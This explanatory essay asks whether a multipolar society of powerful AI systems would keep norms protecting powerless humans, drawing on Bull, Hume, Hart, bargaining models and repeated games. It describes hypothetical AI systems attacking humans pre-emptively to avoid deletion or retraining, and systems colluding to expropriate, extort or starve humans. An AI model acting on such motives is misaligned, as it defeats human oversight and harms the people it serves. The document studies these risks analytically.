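# Whether a society of powerful AI systems could sustain norms protecting weaker parties

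## The question and the ideas it rests on

In writing on advanced artificial intelligence, a multipolar world is one with several powerful AI systems, or groups of them, none of which can dominate the others alone. Such systems might deal with one another much as states do, following some common rules without a government above them. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether those rules could also protect humans, who by then might be unable to defend themselves.

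Suppose five AI systems of roughly equal strength run the world economy. One makes computer chips, another generates power, and the rest handle transport, finance and defence. Humans own much of the land and many of the shares, and live on rents and dividends, but they produce nothing that any of the five needs. One system works out that within a day it could expropriate the humans, which means taking all their property without consent or payment. The humans are a weaker party, meaning one that cannot by its own force stop the others from taking what it has. The other four systems could stop the seizure, though they would lose something by doing so. The question is whether they would step in, given that they are not the victims and might prefer a share of the proceeds.

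### Several powers instead of one

The case borrows its setting from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) has a chapter on multipolar scenarios. *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group guide to that chapter, defines such a scenario as one where no single agent takes over the world. The alternative is what Bostrom called a singleton, which could arise if one superintelligent system gained a decisive lead and used it to take control of the world. Almost everything would then depend on that system's values. If it had other uses for human land, nobody else could stop it. With several systems, their values still matter, but so does what each must expect from the others, which game theory, economics and political science can help analyze.

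Bostrom compared an AI system surrounded by others of similar strength to a wealthy charitable foundation. Whatever the foundation's goals, it has reason to obey the law, because the state could fine it or shut it down, and to pay decent wages, because its staff could leave. The AI system might behave acceptably for similar reasons. The comparison does not hold for a system far more powerful than the others, since no fine or boycott can hurt it. Bostrom also doubted that a balance of power among AI systems would arise by itself unless progress were slow, and he thought an initial balance might later collapse into a singleton, a single decision-maker with global control.

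Fairly ordinary economics explains why the humans in the opening case are rich but useless. As *Superintelligence 17* summarises the argument, once machines can cheaply do all human work, human wages fall to about the price of the machines, perhaps below what a person needs to live on. Owners of capital then receive all the income. Humans who own some could become very wealthy even as their share of the economy shrinks towards nothing, because the economy would grow so fast. Bostrom compared this with the history of American horses, whose numbers fell from about 26 million in 1915 to 2 million by the early 1950s, after cars and tractors had taken over their work. Unlike horses, humans own property they could live on when the work runs out, so in this scenario their survival comes to depend on whether others keep respecting ownership. Bostrom assumes strong property rights at the outset, but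 he warned that if the protection were less than perfect, fast-moving machines might strip humans of their wealth before they could react.

### Norms, laws, habits and preferences

A norm is a shared expectation about how to behave, and others are inclined to punish those who break it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* similarly describes norms as a group's rules about what its members may, must or must not do, kept in place by social sanctions.

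Several things besides a norm can produce the same behaviour. An AI system might leave a human's farm alone out of habit, because it has never had a use for the land, and nobody would object if it changed course. It might prefer to leave farms alone, whatever the other systems did. A law might forbid taking farms, with an authority that recognises the rule and officials who apply it. A norm protects the farm if the systems expect one another to leave it alone and would make trouble for one that did not. An observer might be unable to tell these cases apart for years, until the farm became worth taking.

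Norms and laws are hard to tell apart where no authority stands above the parties. *H.L.A. Hart on International Law* (Lesser, 2014) recounts how Hart, a legal philosopher, asked whether international law was really law or only a morality among states. He concluded that it was law, though it differed from domestic law in important ways. Rules among AI systems would be similarly hard to classify. The label matters less to the owner of the farm than whether anyone would act on a breach.

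A second account defines norms by expectations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms*, some theorists, starting with the economist Thomas Schelling, treat norms as clusters of self-fulfilling expectations. People conform because they expect others to, and by conforming they make the expectation true. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri adds that people must also prefer to conform on condition that others do. On her account, punishment often accompanies a norm but isn't part of its definition. Punishment is hard to leave out of a norm protecting humans, because a system that would gain from seizing their property needs some reason not to. But the condition matters too, because if each of the five systems came to believe that the others were about to take human property, each would have a reason to take it first, even though none had changed its mind about humans.

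### Bull's society without a government

*The Anarchical Society* (1977), by the Australian international relations scholar Hedley Bull, is the best-known account of how powerful parties can keep common rules without a ruler. Bull used "anarchical" to mean only the absence of government. He distinguished a system of states, in which each state has to take account of what the others do, from an international society, in which states also consider themselves bound by common rules. The members of an international society share institutions, which for Bull included diplomacy, international law, the balance of power, the managing role of the great powers, and even war, when states fight to uphold the rules.

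Bull argued that every society, domestic or international, pursues three elementary aims: to make life reasonably secure against violence, to see that people keep their promises, and to keep the possession of things stable and free from endless challenge. As Hall explains in *Taming the Anarchical Society*, Bull held that people contrive arrangements to serve these aims, which may or may not include formal rules and a means of enforcing them. A society could therefore exist without a sovereign. Hall calls this "Hobbes minus Leviathan", because the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes had thought that people could escape a war of all against all only by submitting to a ruler, his Leviathan. Hall finds Bull's argument ingenious but sees problems in it.

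The three aims can be used to test whether humans are protected. Security against violence would mean that no AI system kills or injures humans, either by direct attack or by slower means such as paving over the farmland that feeds them. Keeping promises would cover pensions, leases and dividends, as well as any agreement humans made with AI systems while humans still had the power to insist on it. Stable possession would mean that owners keep their land and shares in practice as well as on paper. A company would fail this part of the test if it let its human shareholders keep their certificates but issued a billion new shares to an AI system for free.

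This is a minimal standard. Humans could enjoy all three and still own only a tiny share of the economy, with no say in how the rest of it runs. The three aims also don't rule out government by AI systems, since a subject people can be safe, solvent and own property. Bull gave the society of states further aims of its own, including the independence of its members. A norm against ruling humans would have to resemble that aim.

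Bull's account is an uncertain guide for two reasons. First, he thought states could do without a government more easily than individuals could, partly because a state is harder to destroy than a person and depends less on its neighbours for its daily needs. AI systems with copies running in many places might be hardy in the same way, but humans would not be. Second, a society can secure life, promises and property for its members without protecting anyone else. States become members through recognition, which means that the existing members accept them as holding rights under their rules. The membership line separates those whom a society's norms protect from those whom they do not. Very weak states have survived on the protected side of that line, which is a large part of the analogy's appeal, but nothing in Bull's argument puts humans on that side.

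### The doubt in Hume and Hart

Two centuries before Bull, the Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), gave a reason to expect that they would fall on the other. Hume argued that the rules of justice, chiefly those about property, exist only because they are useful. If goods were so plentiful that anyone could immediately replace whatever another took, there would be no point in calling anything one's own. In a famine or a shipwreck, need overrides property. Justice applies in the ordinary condition between these extremes, where people are partly selfish, most goods take work to produce, and everyone gains if no one takes what others have.

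Hume then imagined a species living among humans that was rational but so much weaker, in body and mind, that it could never make humans feel its resentment. He thought humans would have a duty to be humane and treat these creatures gently, but would owe them no justice, and the creatures could have no property that humans had to respect. The creatures would have to hand over whatever humans wanted, with "our compassion and kindness the only check". Hume did not consider such unequal dealings a society.

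In *Hume on Resentment*, Annette Baier points out that Hume's creatures can obey, give up possessions, and resent their inferior status. But they can't make anyone feel the effects of that resentment. Humans in the opening case are in the same position, since they would understand exactly what the five systems were doing but would not be helped by knowing it.

Hume compared the case to real ones. He said animals plainly stand in this relation to humans. Europeans had imagined themselves equally far above the peoples he called Indians, and had thrown off "all restraints of justice, and even of humanity" in treating them. This example weakens his assurance about gentle treatment, because the Europeans thought themselves safe from retaliation and were not gentle. It also suggests that the strong need only believe in their superiority to act on it. His remaining example points the other way.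 In many nations men held women in something close to slavery and together had the force to keep them there, yet women were commonly able to break up the men's alliance and win a share in the rights of society. Hume attributed this to charm and skilful persuasion. Even if that explanation is wrong, the weaker side in this example gained its rights by dividing the stronger one.

Hume's conclusion about the powerless creatures rests on the premise that the strong never suffer any inconvenience from using their power. The premise is reasonable if the strong act as one body. But in a multipolar world with five strong parties, one of them may suffer for what it does to the weak because another objects, and then a rule protecting the weak has some use to the strong. Hume thought that justice spreads from the family to the wider society, and then to dealings between societies, as people discover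 its advantages. But on his account it spreads because it is useful to both sides, and the humans in the opening case have nothing useful to offer the strong.

In *Laws and Morals*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart asked which rules any society must have if its members want to survive, given some obvious facts about them. People are vulnerable to attack and approximately equal in strength, and their altruism, resources, understanding and strength of will are all limited. Hart derived from these facts a minimum set of rules protecting persons, property and promises, which are very nearly Bull's three aims. He thought that approximate equality, more than any other fact, makes a system of mutual restraint necessary, because no individual is strong enough to dominate the others for long without help.

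Equality also makes punishment workable. Hart reasoned that when some people are far more powerful than others, the rule-breakers may be stronger than those who support the rules, and trying to punish them may do as much harm as leaving them alone. The weak would then submit to the strong on the best terms they could get and live under what Hart called their "protection". Several centres of power would form, each around a strong man. These might fight occasionally or keep an uneasy peace for fear of defeat. They might also accept some kind of rules for matters they did not think worth a war.

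This is a fair sketch of a multipolar world that includes humans. By definition, the AI systems are close enough in strength that none can dominate the others alone, so Hart's reasoning gives them grounds for rules among themselves, but it gives humans a patron at best. The systems' rules might also look unfamiliar. Hart observed that if people stopped being vulnerable to one another, one obvious reason for the rule against killing would vanish. Systems that can restore themselves from copies might care a good deal about theft but very little about killing. A code built for their needs would then lack a rule against killing, which is the rule humans need most.

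Hume's and Hart's arguments show only that the weak cannot count on rules that the strong keep purely for their mutual safety. The powerless can still be protected in other ways. Human law protects infants, who can neither retaliate nor bargain, because adults care about them and will punish other adults who harm them. Protection for humans would likewise need some support beyond the AI systems' interest in their mutual safety.

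### What might hold the strong back

One possible support for norms protecting weaker parties is leverage, meaning what a party can withhold from another or the harm it can inflict. Bargaining theorists measure leverage against the disagreement point, which is what each party is left with if bargaining fails. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue from game-theoretic models that under present law humans and AI systems would probably be caught in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does best by attacking, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither attacked. They propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, so that the two sides could profit from many small exchanges. This leverage lasts as long as humans have something to sell or withhold, but the opening case assumes that they have nothing.

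If humans cannot punish violations themselves, other AI systems might do it for them. In third-party enforcement, parties other than the victim punish a violation. They may use force or ostracism, which is exclusion from trade, cooperation or status. A system might punish an attack on humans because it had a stake in them, for instance as customers or allies, or because it feared the precedent. Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, treats the existing property system as a focal point, a solution people settle on because each expects the others to settle on it. If AI systems break it by expropriating humans, they may have to wonder which of them will be next. Assadi says that the argument works only if the systems would lose more than they gained by moving to a different focal point. He names three rivals to the present arrangement: property rights for a single superintelligent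 entity, for those with superhuman ability to coordinate, or for AI systems alone. If only AI systems had property rights, the five systems could take everything humans own and still respect one another's property.

The remaining support is care, the weight an AI system gives to human welfare for its own sake. It includes what Hume called compassion and kindness. Care does not depend on humans being useful or dangerous, so it could survive even if they lost all their leverage. But it could also be limited to one or two of the five systems, and its value to humans would then depend on what those systems were able and willing to make the others do.

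## What a weaker party can secure by its own leverage

Many people expect humans to be safe among far more capable AI systems because the two will trade. An AI system that profits from human work would lose that profit if it killed or robbed the workers. Mohseni (2026) collects several versions of this hope in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson holds that where AI complements human work, people remain indispensable and so keep bargaining power in both politics and the labour market. The economics writer Noah Smith argues that most people may still find well-paid jobs even when AI is better at every task, because the supply of AI will be limited.

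### From attack to trade

Salib and Goldstein use game theory to analyze this hope. Under current law, an AI system is the property of the company that made it. The company may delete or retrain the system at will, and has reason to do so whenever a replacement would serve the company better. A system with its own goals can foresee this, which gives it a reason to disable humans before they disable it. Humans who foresee that have a reason to act sooner.

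*AI Rights for Human Safety* models conflict between humans and AIs as a prisoner's dilemma. If neither side attacks, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5,000 and the victim gets nothing. If both attack, they destroy much of what they are fighting over and get 1,000 each. Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with a third of what peace would have given them.

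The rights that Salib and Goldstein propose would make small, ordinary deals enforceable. A system might design a vaccine in return for some computing time. Each side would be tempted to take what it was promised and give nothing back, but if a court can make a cheat pay damages, both sides do best by keeping the bargain, and both gain. Threats of punishment would not help, since a system that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose. A peace treaty would not help either, because if either side broke it, there would be no court left to hear the case.

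Each exchange earns each side only 3, compared with 5,000 for a successful attack, but an attack can happen only once and trade can continue. After 1,667 exchanges each side has earned 5,001, and peace becomes worth more than conquest to a side that expects the other to keep trading. A side that expects an attack still does best to attack first, so fear alone could start a war. Salib and Goldstein therefore want humans to grant AIs the rights early, while doing so is plainly a sacrifice, to show that humans mean to cooperate.

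The calculation leaves out impatience. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting future gains would only mean more rounds, but this is true only if the discount is tiny. If the gain from each exchange starts at 3 and shrinks by a fixed percentage each round, the total can exceed 5,000 only if that percentage is below 0.06%, even if trade never ends. At one exchange a day, future gains could lose no more than about a fifth of their value per year. The payoffs are only illustrative, but they show that an impatient AI system might prefer to attack however long the trade could last.

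It would be worse if both sides knew when the trade would end. In the last round, an attack brings 5,000 and a sale brings 3, so both sides would attack. Expecting that, both would attack in the round before, and so on back to the start. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their argument needs trade with no fixed end, so humans must stay worth trading with.

They accordingly limit their proposal to AI systems of moderate power. They think this range is wide, since even a system that is better than humans at everything might gain from trade or fear what a war would destroy. But it excludes the most powerful systems, which would need nothing from humans and could defeat them at no real risk, so rights would give these systems no reason to keep the peace. The five systems in the opening case need nothing from humans, so they fall within the range only if humans could still do them serious damage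 when attacked.

### Peace on worse terms

A party can have good reason to accept a peace that leaves it much poorer. Salib and Goldstein imagine a war over all resources that would destroy 20 per cent of them and that each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can therefore expect 40 per cent from fighting. This is its disagreement point, and it will accept any peaceful division that gives it more.

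If the human chance of winning now falls to 5 per cent, humans can expect only 4 per cent from a war and the AI systems 76 per cent. Both sides then prefer peace if humans get between 4 and 24 per cent. Humans who had owned half of everything would therefore lose more than half of their share without a war.

Mohseni compares the peaceful bargain with what humans had before AI, which he calls the no-interaction baseline. Biologists call a relationship a mutualism if both species do better than they would without each other, and he applies the same test to humans and AI. Bargaining guarantees humans only the disagreement point, which is what they would get if bargaining broke down. That may be far below the baseline, because in a breakdown humans could lose land, energy or lives that were safe before AI existed.

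### How much leverage is enough

In Mohseni's model, humans and an AI system divide one unit of resources, and humans get a share x. The human payoff is 1 − e^(−sx), where s is how productive the resources are in human hands. Before AI, humans had all the resources and s was 1. If AI makes the resources ten times as productive, s is 10, and humans are as well off as before with a tenth of them. Mohseni first supposes that the AI system does not care about humans, and so leaves them resources only if it benefits from doing so.

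Whether it pays depends on how much the system could produce alone. Mohseni calls this fraction θ (theta). At θ = 0 the system can do nothing without humans, and at θ = 1 it does not need them at all. Suppose it would produce 100 units with all the resources and full human cooperation, but only 80 units without the humans, so that θ is 0.8. If it leaves humans a tenth of the resources, it produces 90, which is better than 80. If it could produce 95 alone, it would do better to refuse. In general the system gains from cooperation only if the human share is below 1 − θ, which measures its dependence on humans. Exchange can therefore keep humans as well off as before only while θ is below 0.9. (Humans must also get enough to keep them working, but suppose that this takes less than a tenth.)

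The other source of leverage is the damage humans could do if bargaining failed. Mohseni writes this damage as γ (gamma), a fraction of what the system could produce with all the resources at full productivity. The two sources add together, so the system will leave humans any share smaller than 1 − θ + γ if bargaining would otherwise fail. The table applies this to humans who need a share of one tenth.

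| What the AI system can produce alone (θ) | Damage humans can do (γ) | Upper limit on the human share | Can humans get a tenth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 | Yes |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 | No |
| 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.13 | Yes |
| 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.08 | No |
| 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.15 | Yes |

Once the system is fully independent, humans can keep their one-tenth share only if γ exceeds 0.1. Mohseni does not count this arrangement as a mutualism, because the system would be better off without humans and gives them a share only to avoid the damage.

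Making the AI system more capable does not change the limit set by dependence, because it raises the system's output with and without humans in the same proportion. But it does weaken threats. If humans can destroy 15 units of output, γ falls from 0.15 to 0.015 when the system's potential output rises from 100 units to 1,000. Humans would keep this leverage only if the amount they could destroy grew as fast as the system's potential output.

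Salib and Goldstein suggest a device that would cripple the world's production of advanced AI chips if AI systems attacked. This threat is more believable than most because people can live without such chips and losing them would badly harm AI systems. It would work only as long as the systems could neither disable the device nor build factories beyond its reach.

Mohseni assumes, without claiming to prove it, that AI systems will become more independent and harder to hurt as they improve. He allows that new kinds of work for humans might keep appearing, in which case θ need never reach 1. Salib and Goldstein would help preserve work for humans by forbidding AI systems to improve at some of the tasks humans still do better, though humans would then have to do without those improvements. Very unequal partners sometimes stay together in nature, as cells do with the mitochondria that supply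 their energy. But Mohseni points out that the microbe *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to do their essential work.

His standard also differs from the protection of life, promises and property. If humans owned half of the world's resources and the AI systems took four-fifths of that half, humans would be left with a tenth of the world's resources and could still count as no worse off than before, despite an enormous expropriation. But humans might settle for less than they had before AI. In the example, just under 4 per cent of resources would give them half of their old payoff, and they could obtain that share through exchange until θ reached about 0.96. At full independence and with no threat to make, they could not count on even that share.

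### Getting less than the limit

The figures in the table are the most an AI system would concede, and a hard bargainer will concede less. Mohseni finds that if the system has nearly all the bargaining power, humans get only the larger of what they would keep after a breakdown and the minimum that keeps them working. If 5 per cent of resources is enough to keep them working and they would lose most of what they had in a breakdown, they end up with about 62 per cent of their payoff before AI. This can happen even if the system depends on them completely, much as a sole employer in a remote town can pay low wages to workers it could not replace.

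Weak bargaining power can push humans below their baseline long before AI independence alone would. Mohseni traces one possible path along which AI systems gain independence and bargaining power together, while resources in human hands become three times as productive. Humans could in principle stay above their baseline until θ, the AI system's independence, reached two-thirds. But they fall below it at about one-third, when the AI system would still lose most of its output without them.

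He also ran the model on 16,384 combinations of settings. In 62 per cent of them, some division would have left both sides better off than they would have been without each other, but exchange alone left humans above their baseline in only 37 per cent. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose and are not forecasts, but they show how often the gains can go to the other side.

### Comparative advantage and competition

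Economists have a standard argument that the weaker party will always find work. Salib and Goldstein illustrate it with Alice, a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour. She could prepare her own tax return in half an hour, but would lose $500 in fees. Betty, an accountant, takes an hour and charges $300, so Alice hires her even though Alice is faster. Betty has a comparative advantage, meaning that she gives up less by doing the job. Similarly, an AI system short of chips might hire humans to look after its servers so that it could use its computing power for more valuable work than steering a repair robot.

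The weaker party's leverage depends partly on which resource is scarce. Humans can do without AI chips but not without energy. If energy is scarce, keeping a person fed and warm may use more of it than having a machine do that person's work. Salib and Goldstein concede that an AI system would then have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let humans starve. Smith also makes an exception for a world where energy can easily be turned into more computing.

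Even where comparative advantage holds, it shows only that humans add something to production (θ is below 1). Mohseni objects that what they add must also be worth more than what they need. If human work raises an AI system's output from 97 to 100, the system will give up at most 3 per cent of resources for it. That is less than a third of what the humans in the example require, and they would be poorer than before despite having jobs.

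Humans may not even get the jobs at which they have the advantage. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) models work as a sequence of steps and proves that, depending on the surrounding steps, the cheapest arrangement can assign a step to AI no matter how large the human advantage at that step. For example, if AI already does the steps before and after, bringing in a person for the middle one may cost more than it saves. The proof doesn't establish how common such cases are.

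A multipolar world improves humans' position in one way, because several AI systems might compete for their work. In Mohseni's model, when two or more systems bid for humans as a partner, the human share rises to 1 − θ, where the winner gains nothing by winning. This protects humans against hard bargaining. If θ is 0.7, they get 30 per cent, however hard each system would have bargained on its own. But if θ is 0.97, they get only 3 per cent, and more bidders would not raise that share. The systems might also decline to compete, especially if they are copies of one model or work for one company.

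Competition among humans reduces their leverage. Suppose several identical groups could each supply something that an AI system cannot do without. If one group asks for more than it would have if bargaining broke down, another can undercut it, until the group that gets the deal is no better off than it would have been without one. Mohseni proves that this happens however badly the system needs the input. If a billion people could all maintain servers, each would have almost no leverage, even though the servers would fail if nobody maintained them. They could regain leverage by bargaining as a group, if they could stop members from making separate deals.

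Leverage belongs to whoever controls something that the AI systems cannot get elsewhere. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5 per cent of people control such an input, perhaps chips and the supply chain behind them. They stay above their baseline through exchange until θ reaches 0.92, while everyone else is already below it at 0.5. The gap arises because he assumes that the others bargain from a weaker position and would lose more in a breakdown. When he gives them the same terms as the 5 per cent, they too are above their baseline at 0.5. Even so, keeping chips under human control might protect the people who own the chip factories and do nothing for the rest, unless the owners chose to share.

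### Whether AI systems would bother to harm humans

A party without leverage is in danger only if someone has a reason to harm it. Barnett (2024), in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, favours legal rights for AI systems on much the same grounds as Salib and Goldstein. In the discussion under his post, he argues that once human labour hardly matters, harming humans would be easier but there would also be less reason to do it, because humans would no longer control much that stood in the way of AI systems. He compares humans in that position to hunter-gatherers, who hardly affect anyone else's plans today. If hunter-gatherers ran the world's major governments, someone who disagreed with their policies might have reason to fight them.

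Barnett considers the reply that humans might be more like wild animals, which people kill without meaning to when they clear a forest. He thinks humans would fare better because they can negotiate, plan and make agreements, and because they might enhance their own minds to keep up. He also suggests that AI systems might protect weaker agents in case they become the weaker ones themselves. Even if the outcome were less than ideal, he expects humans could secure something like a comfortable retirement, though he admits he has not fully defended this.

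Mohseni accepts that if AI systems can get everything they want without touching what humans have, humans lose nothing in a breakdown and keep their baseline without any leverage. The disagreement is over whether the systems would want what humans have. Barnett's comparison explains why nobody would attack humans for being an obstacle, but humans could still be living on useful land. Farmers and ranchers drove hunter-gatherers off much of their territory because they wanted the land, and hunter-gatherers often could not keep it even when they were able to negotiate.

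Mohseni adds that AI systems could harm humans without a war, by outbidding them for land, energy and materials. Who suffers depends on who owns these things. A farmer who owns land gets richer as bids rise, while a tenant who has to buy food and pay rent may be unable to afford either. Lawful trade could therefore ruin people who own nothing. Owners are safe as long as the AI systems keep paying for what they take, and the comfortable retirement Barnett describes relies on the same restraint.

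A commenter on *Consider granting AIs freedom* doubted that the restraint would last. The AI systems could agree to threaten humans with war and demand their property in exchange for peace. As the systems came to have less to lose from a war, they would demand more, until the best offer humans could get was a painless death. Barnett replied that such extortion might happen, but he did not think it would leave humans worse off than if AI had never existed, because AI would make the economy so much larger. Mohseni's distinction between the baseline and the disagreement point exposes a gap in this reply. A larger economy helps humans only if they get some of it, and a fully independent AI system that neither cares about them nor fears them has no reason to leave them any.

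Growth reduces the share of resources needed to support humans. If humans' resources became a hundred times as productive, a hundredth of the total would restore their old standard of living. A system with limited aims might not find so small a share worth taking, so Barnett may well be right about such systems. Mohseni's bleaker conclusion applies to systems that can always use more resources. He also notes that technology can reduce the land, food and energy people need only up to a point. Even if four out of five systems had all they needed, humans would still be in danger from a fifth that could always use more.

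The law might restrain the fifth system. Mohseni treats any penalty for harming humans as part of γ, so a fully independent system would leave humans their tenth only if it expected to lose more than a tenth of its potential output otherwise. Humans could not impose such a penalty in the opening case, but the other four systems could. Mohseni concludes that it would then matter whether the enforcers cared about humans. Care would help, but one AI system might also punish another for its own reasons.

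## How the strong can enforce a norm that protects someone else

If one of the five systems seized the humans' property, the humans could do nothing about it. But the system would still need chips, electricity or transport from the other four. If they refused to deal with it, as states sometimes do with a state that violates a norm, it might lose more than it gained from the seizure. Game theorists study this kind of enforcement with repeated games, in which the same parties meet round after round and can respond to what happened before.

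### When restraint pays

Call the gain from the seizure g. The violator gets it once, and then loses c in every later round because the others punish it. How much the later losses matter depends on δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of the next round relative to the present one. A loss of c in the next round counts as δc today, the same loss a round later counts as δ²c, and so on without end. These add up to δc/(1 − δ), so the system does better to leave the property alone if

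g ≤ δc/(1 − δ).

Suppose the property is worth 10 and the violator loses 1 per round to punishment. Restraint is then the better choice only if δ is at least 10/11, or about 0.91. If only half of the other systems take part, c falls to 0.5 and δ has to be at least 0.95. The result is the same if all of them would punish but have only an even chance of identifying the violator.

How demanding 0.91 is depends on how long a round lasts. If the others can take back a tenth of the gain every day, they will deter even a very impatient system. If they can take back a tenth only every ten years, they will deter only a system that discounts the future by less than about 1 per cent a year. The weight δ also reflects the chance that there will be a next round, so even a patient system has little to fear from a chipmaker's boycott if it expects to have its own chip factories soon.

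### Why anyone pays to punish

The formula assumes that the others will punish the violator, but a chipmaker that boycotts the violator loses a customer and gains nothing in return, because the stolen property was never its own. Henrich and Boyd (2001), who study the evolution of cooperation, describe punishment as a public good, which also benefits people who cooperate but never punish, usually called second-order free riders. In the opening case, the power supplier could keep selling to the violator while the chipmaker lost sales by boycotting it. If all four reasoned this way, nobody would punish, c would be zero, and no amount of patience would restrain the violator.

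The political scientist Robert Axelrod proposed an answer in 1986, which is that people may also punish those who fail to punish. He called this kind of norm a metanorm. He tested the idea in a computer simulation with 20 players, each with some degree of boldness and vengefulness. Four times in each generation, a player could cheat, which earned it 3 points and took 1 from every other player. The risk of being noticed varied each time, and a player cheated if the risk was lower than its boldness. Any player that noticed might punish the cheat, with a probability set by its vengefulness. The cheat then lost 9 points and the punisher lost 2. High scorers left two offspring, average scorers one and low scorers none, with a few random mutations.

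Axelrod ran this version five times, for 100 generations each. At first the vengeful players drove boldness down. But punishers lost points, so players that left punishing to others did better, and vengefulness declined too. In two runs, boldness then returned and cheating was widespread by the end. In two more, both traits ended low, which left little to stop cheating from coming back. Only one run ended with something like a norm in place. Axelrod then let players punish anyone they noticed letting a cheat go, with the same point losses as before. In all five runs of this new version, vengefulness ended high and boldness low. But he found that the metanorm could not get started if the players began with too little vengefulness.

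Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt Axelrod's simulation and got the opposite results by running it longer or slightly changing some settings. Axelrod's players were also equals, and each lost a point whenever another cheated, so those who punished were victims too, but the five AI systems would lose nothing when one of them robbed humans.

But the logic of a metanorm does not depend on the simulation. Suppose the power supplier would lose 2 in all by boycotting the violator, but the others will boycott any system that keeps trading with the violator, and the supplier would lose 1 per round if they boycotted it. The same formula, with g = 2, shows that the supplier should join the boycott if δ is at least 0.67, whereas the violator's own restraint required at least 0.91. A system will often lose less by joining a boycott than by giving up the spoils of a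 violation, so a threat just strong enough to deter a violator can be more than enough to get other systems to join the boycott.

Somebody still has to punish the system that trades with the violator, and somebody has to punish those who fail to punish it. Henrich and Boyd are sceptical of explanations that rely on an endless chain of punishers. They suggest that people tend to copy what most others do. Where nearly everyone obeys a norm, there is seldom anyone to punish, so people who are willing to punish lose little by it, and even a weak tendency to copy the majority can keep them willing.

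A group can also reduce the burden of punishing by sharing it. Scientific American's *Punishing Cheaters Promotes the Evolution of Cooperation* describes a 2010 model by Robert Boyd, Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles in which group members punish a cheat only when enough others are ready to join them. Nobody has to face a cheat alone, and the burden on each punisher falls as more take part. Five AI systems could probably arrange this more easily than a large crowd. But if one of the five cheats, only four are left to punish it, and each one that stays out removes a quarter of the penalty.

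### Norms that help nobody

Punishment enforces bad rules just as well as good ones. *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* (Boyd and Richerson, 1992) centres on a strategy called moralistic. A moralistic player obeys the rule and punishes anyone who breaks it or who fails to punish when the rule demands it. Where nearly everyone plays this way, a lone dissenter faces punishment from the whole group and does better to conform, provided that being punished is worse than obeying. This reasoning applies whatever the rule requires, and Boyd and Richerson proved that such punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour, even one that harms each individual who follows it and does the group no good.

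Five AI systems could therefore keep up a rule against robbing humans, with each obeying because the others would punish it if it didn't. The same threat of punishment could also keep up a rule that every system must help rob humans. A system that refused, or that secretly sold food to the victims, would then lose its trading partners.

People will enforce harmful rules in the laboratory too. In *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues (2017) put subjects in groups of four and let them keep their money or pay some of it into a common pot. For every unit paid in, each member received 0.2 units, so the group lost 0.2 units. Subjects paid in an average of 0.7 units per round when they could not punish one another and 3.4 when they could, and the heaviest punishment fell on those who gave little. Including what they spent on punishing, members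 of groups with punishment ended up 10.8 units poorer than those in groups without it.

In a follow-up, Abbink and colleagues showed the instructions to new subjects and asked them how appropriate each contribution would be. More than half rated paying in nothing as very inappropriate, although it was best for the group. Some subjects first saw a record of 19 rounds of play. Records of games without punishment made subjects less critical of paying in nothing, perhaps because they could see what the norm was costing. When the games included punishment, subjects condemned paying in nothing more strongly the more punishment they saw. A harmful norm might fade as its costs become clear, but punishment seems to slow this down.

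A norm's usefulness may not make it more likely to arise. In the model from *Interaction between games give rise to the evolution of moral norms of cooperation*, harmful norms are as likely to evolve as beneficial ones, because their evolution depends on how much individuals give up by obeying them, not on how much the group benefits. In other models, useful norms have an advantage. But a norm protecting humans might be of no use to the AI systems that would have to enforce it, and then it would not have that advantage.

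### Helping those who can never repay

The philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf defends a version of justice as mutual advantage, the view that the rules of justice are those that benefit everyone who follows them. In *Sharing with the vulnerable?*, Eriksson (2022) describes Vanderschraaf's theory as one in which justice consists of the principles that rational, self-interested agents would choose to settle partly conflicting interests. Critics have long objected that such a theory leaves out people who have nothing to contribute, as Hume left out his powerless creatures. In 2011 Vanderschraaf answered with the provider–recipient game, a repeated game in which self-interested parties do help the powerless.

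In each round of the game, one party needs help and another can provide it at some loss to itself. A strong party can be in either role, but a vulnerable party can only be the one that needs help. Everyone starts in good standing. A strong party that refuses to help someone in good standing loses its own good standing, and others may then refuse to help it without penalty. The vulnerable never lose their standing, because nobody asks them for help.

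Suppose that over ten rounds a strong party needs help four times and receives six requests for help, two of them from vulnerable parties. Receiving help adds 5 points and giving it subtracts 1. A party that always helps gains 20 points and loses 6, for a net gain of 14, or 1.4 per round. If it turns a vulnerable party away, it avoids losing 1 point but loses the 1.4 in every later round, because the other strong parties stop helping it. By the formula above, it should help if δ is at least 0.42, even though the vulnerable party never helps it in return.

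Hume's conclusion about the powerless therefore doesn't follow from their weakness alone. But the game has another stable outcome, in which refusing a vulnerable party doesn't affect anyone's standing. Each strong party answers only the four requests from its equals and ends up with 16 instead of 14. Nobody then has a selfish reason to help the vulnerable, since a party that did so would lower its own total without improving its standing.

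The philosophical dispute is about this second outcome. Sugden (2021), in *Hume’s theory of justice and Vanderschraaf’s Vulnerablity Objection*, notes that Vanderschraaf's account of justice allows rules that protect the vulnerable but does not require them. *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* separates the charge that such a theory cannot protect the vulnerable from the charge that it doesn't guarantee their protection. A single example of protection refutes only the first charge. In the worked example, self-interested parties choosing a rule at the outset would have a small reason to exclude the vulnerable.

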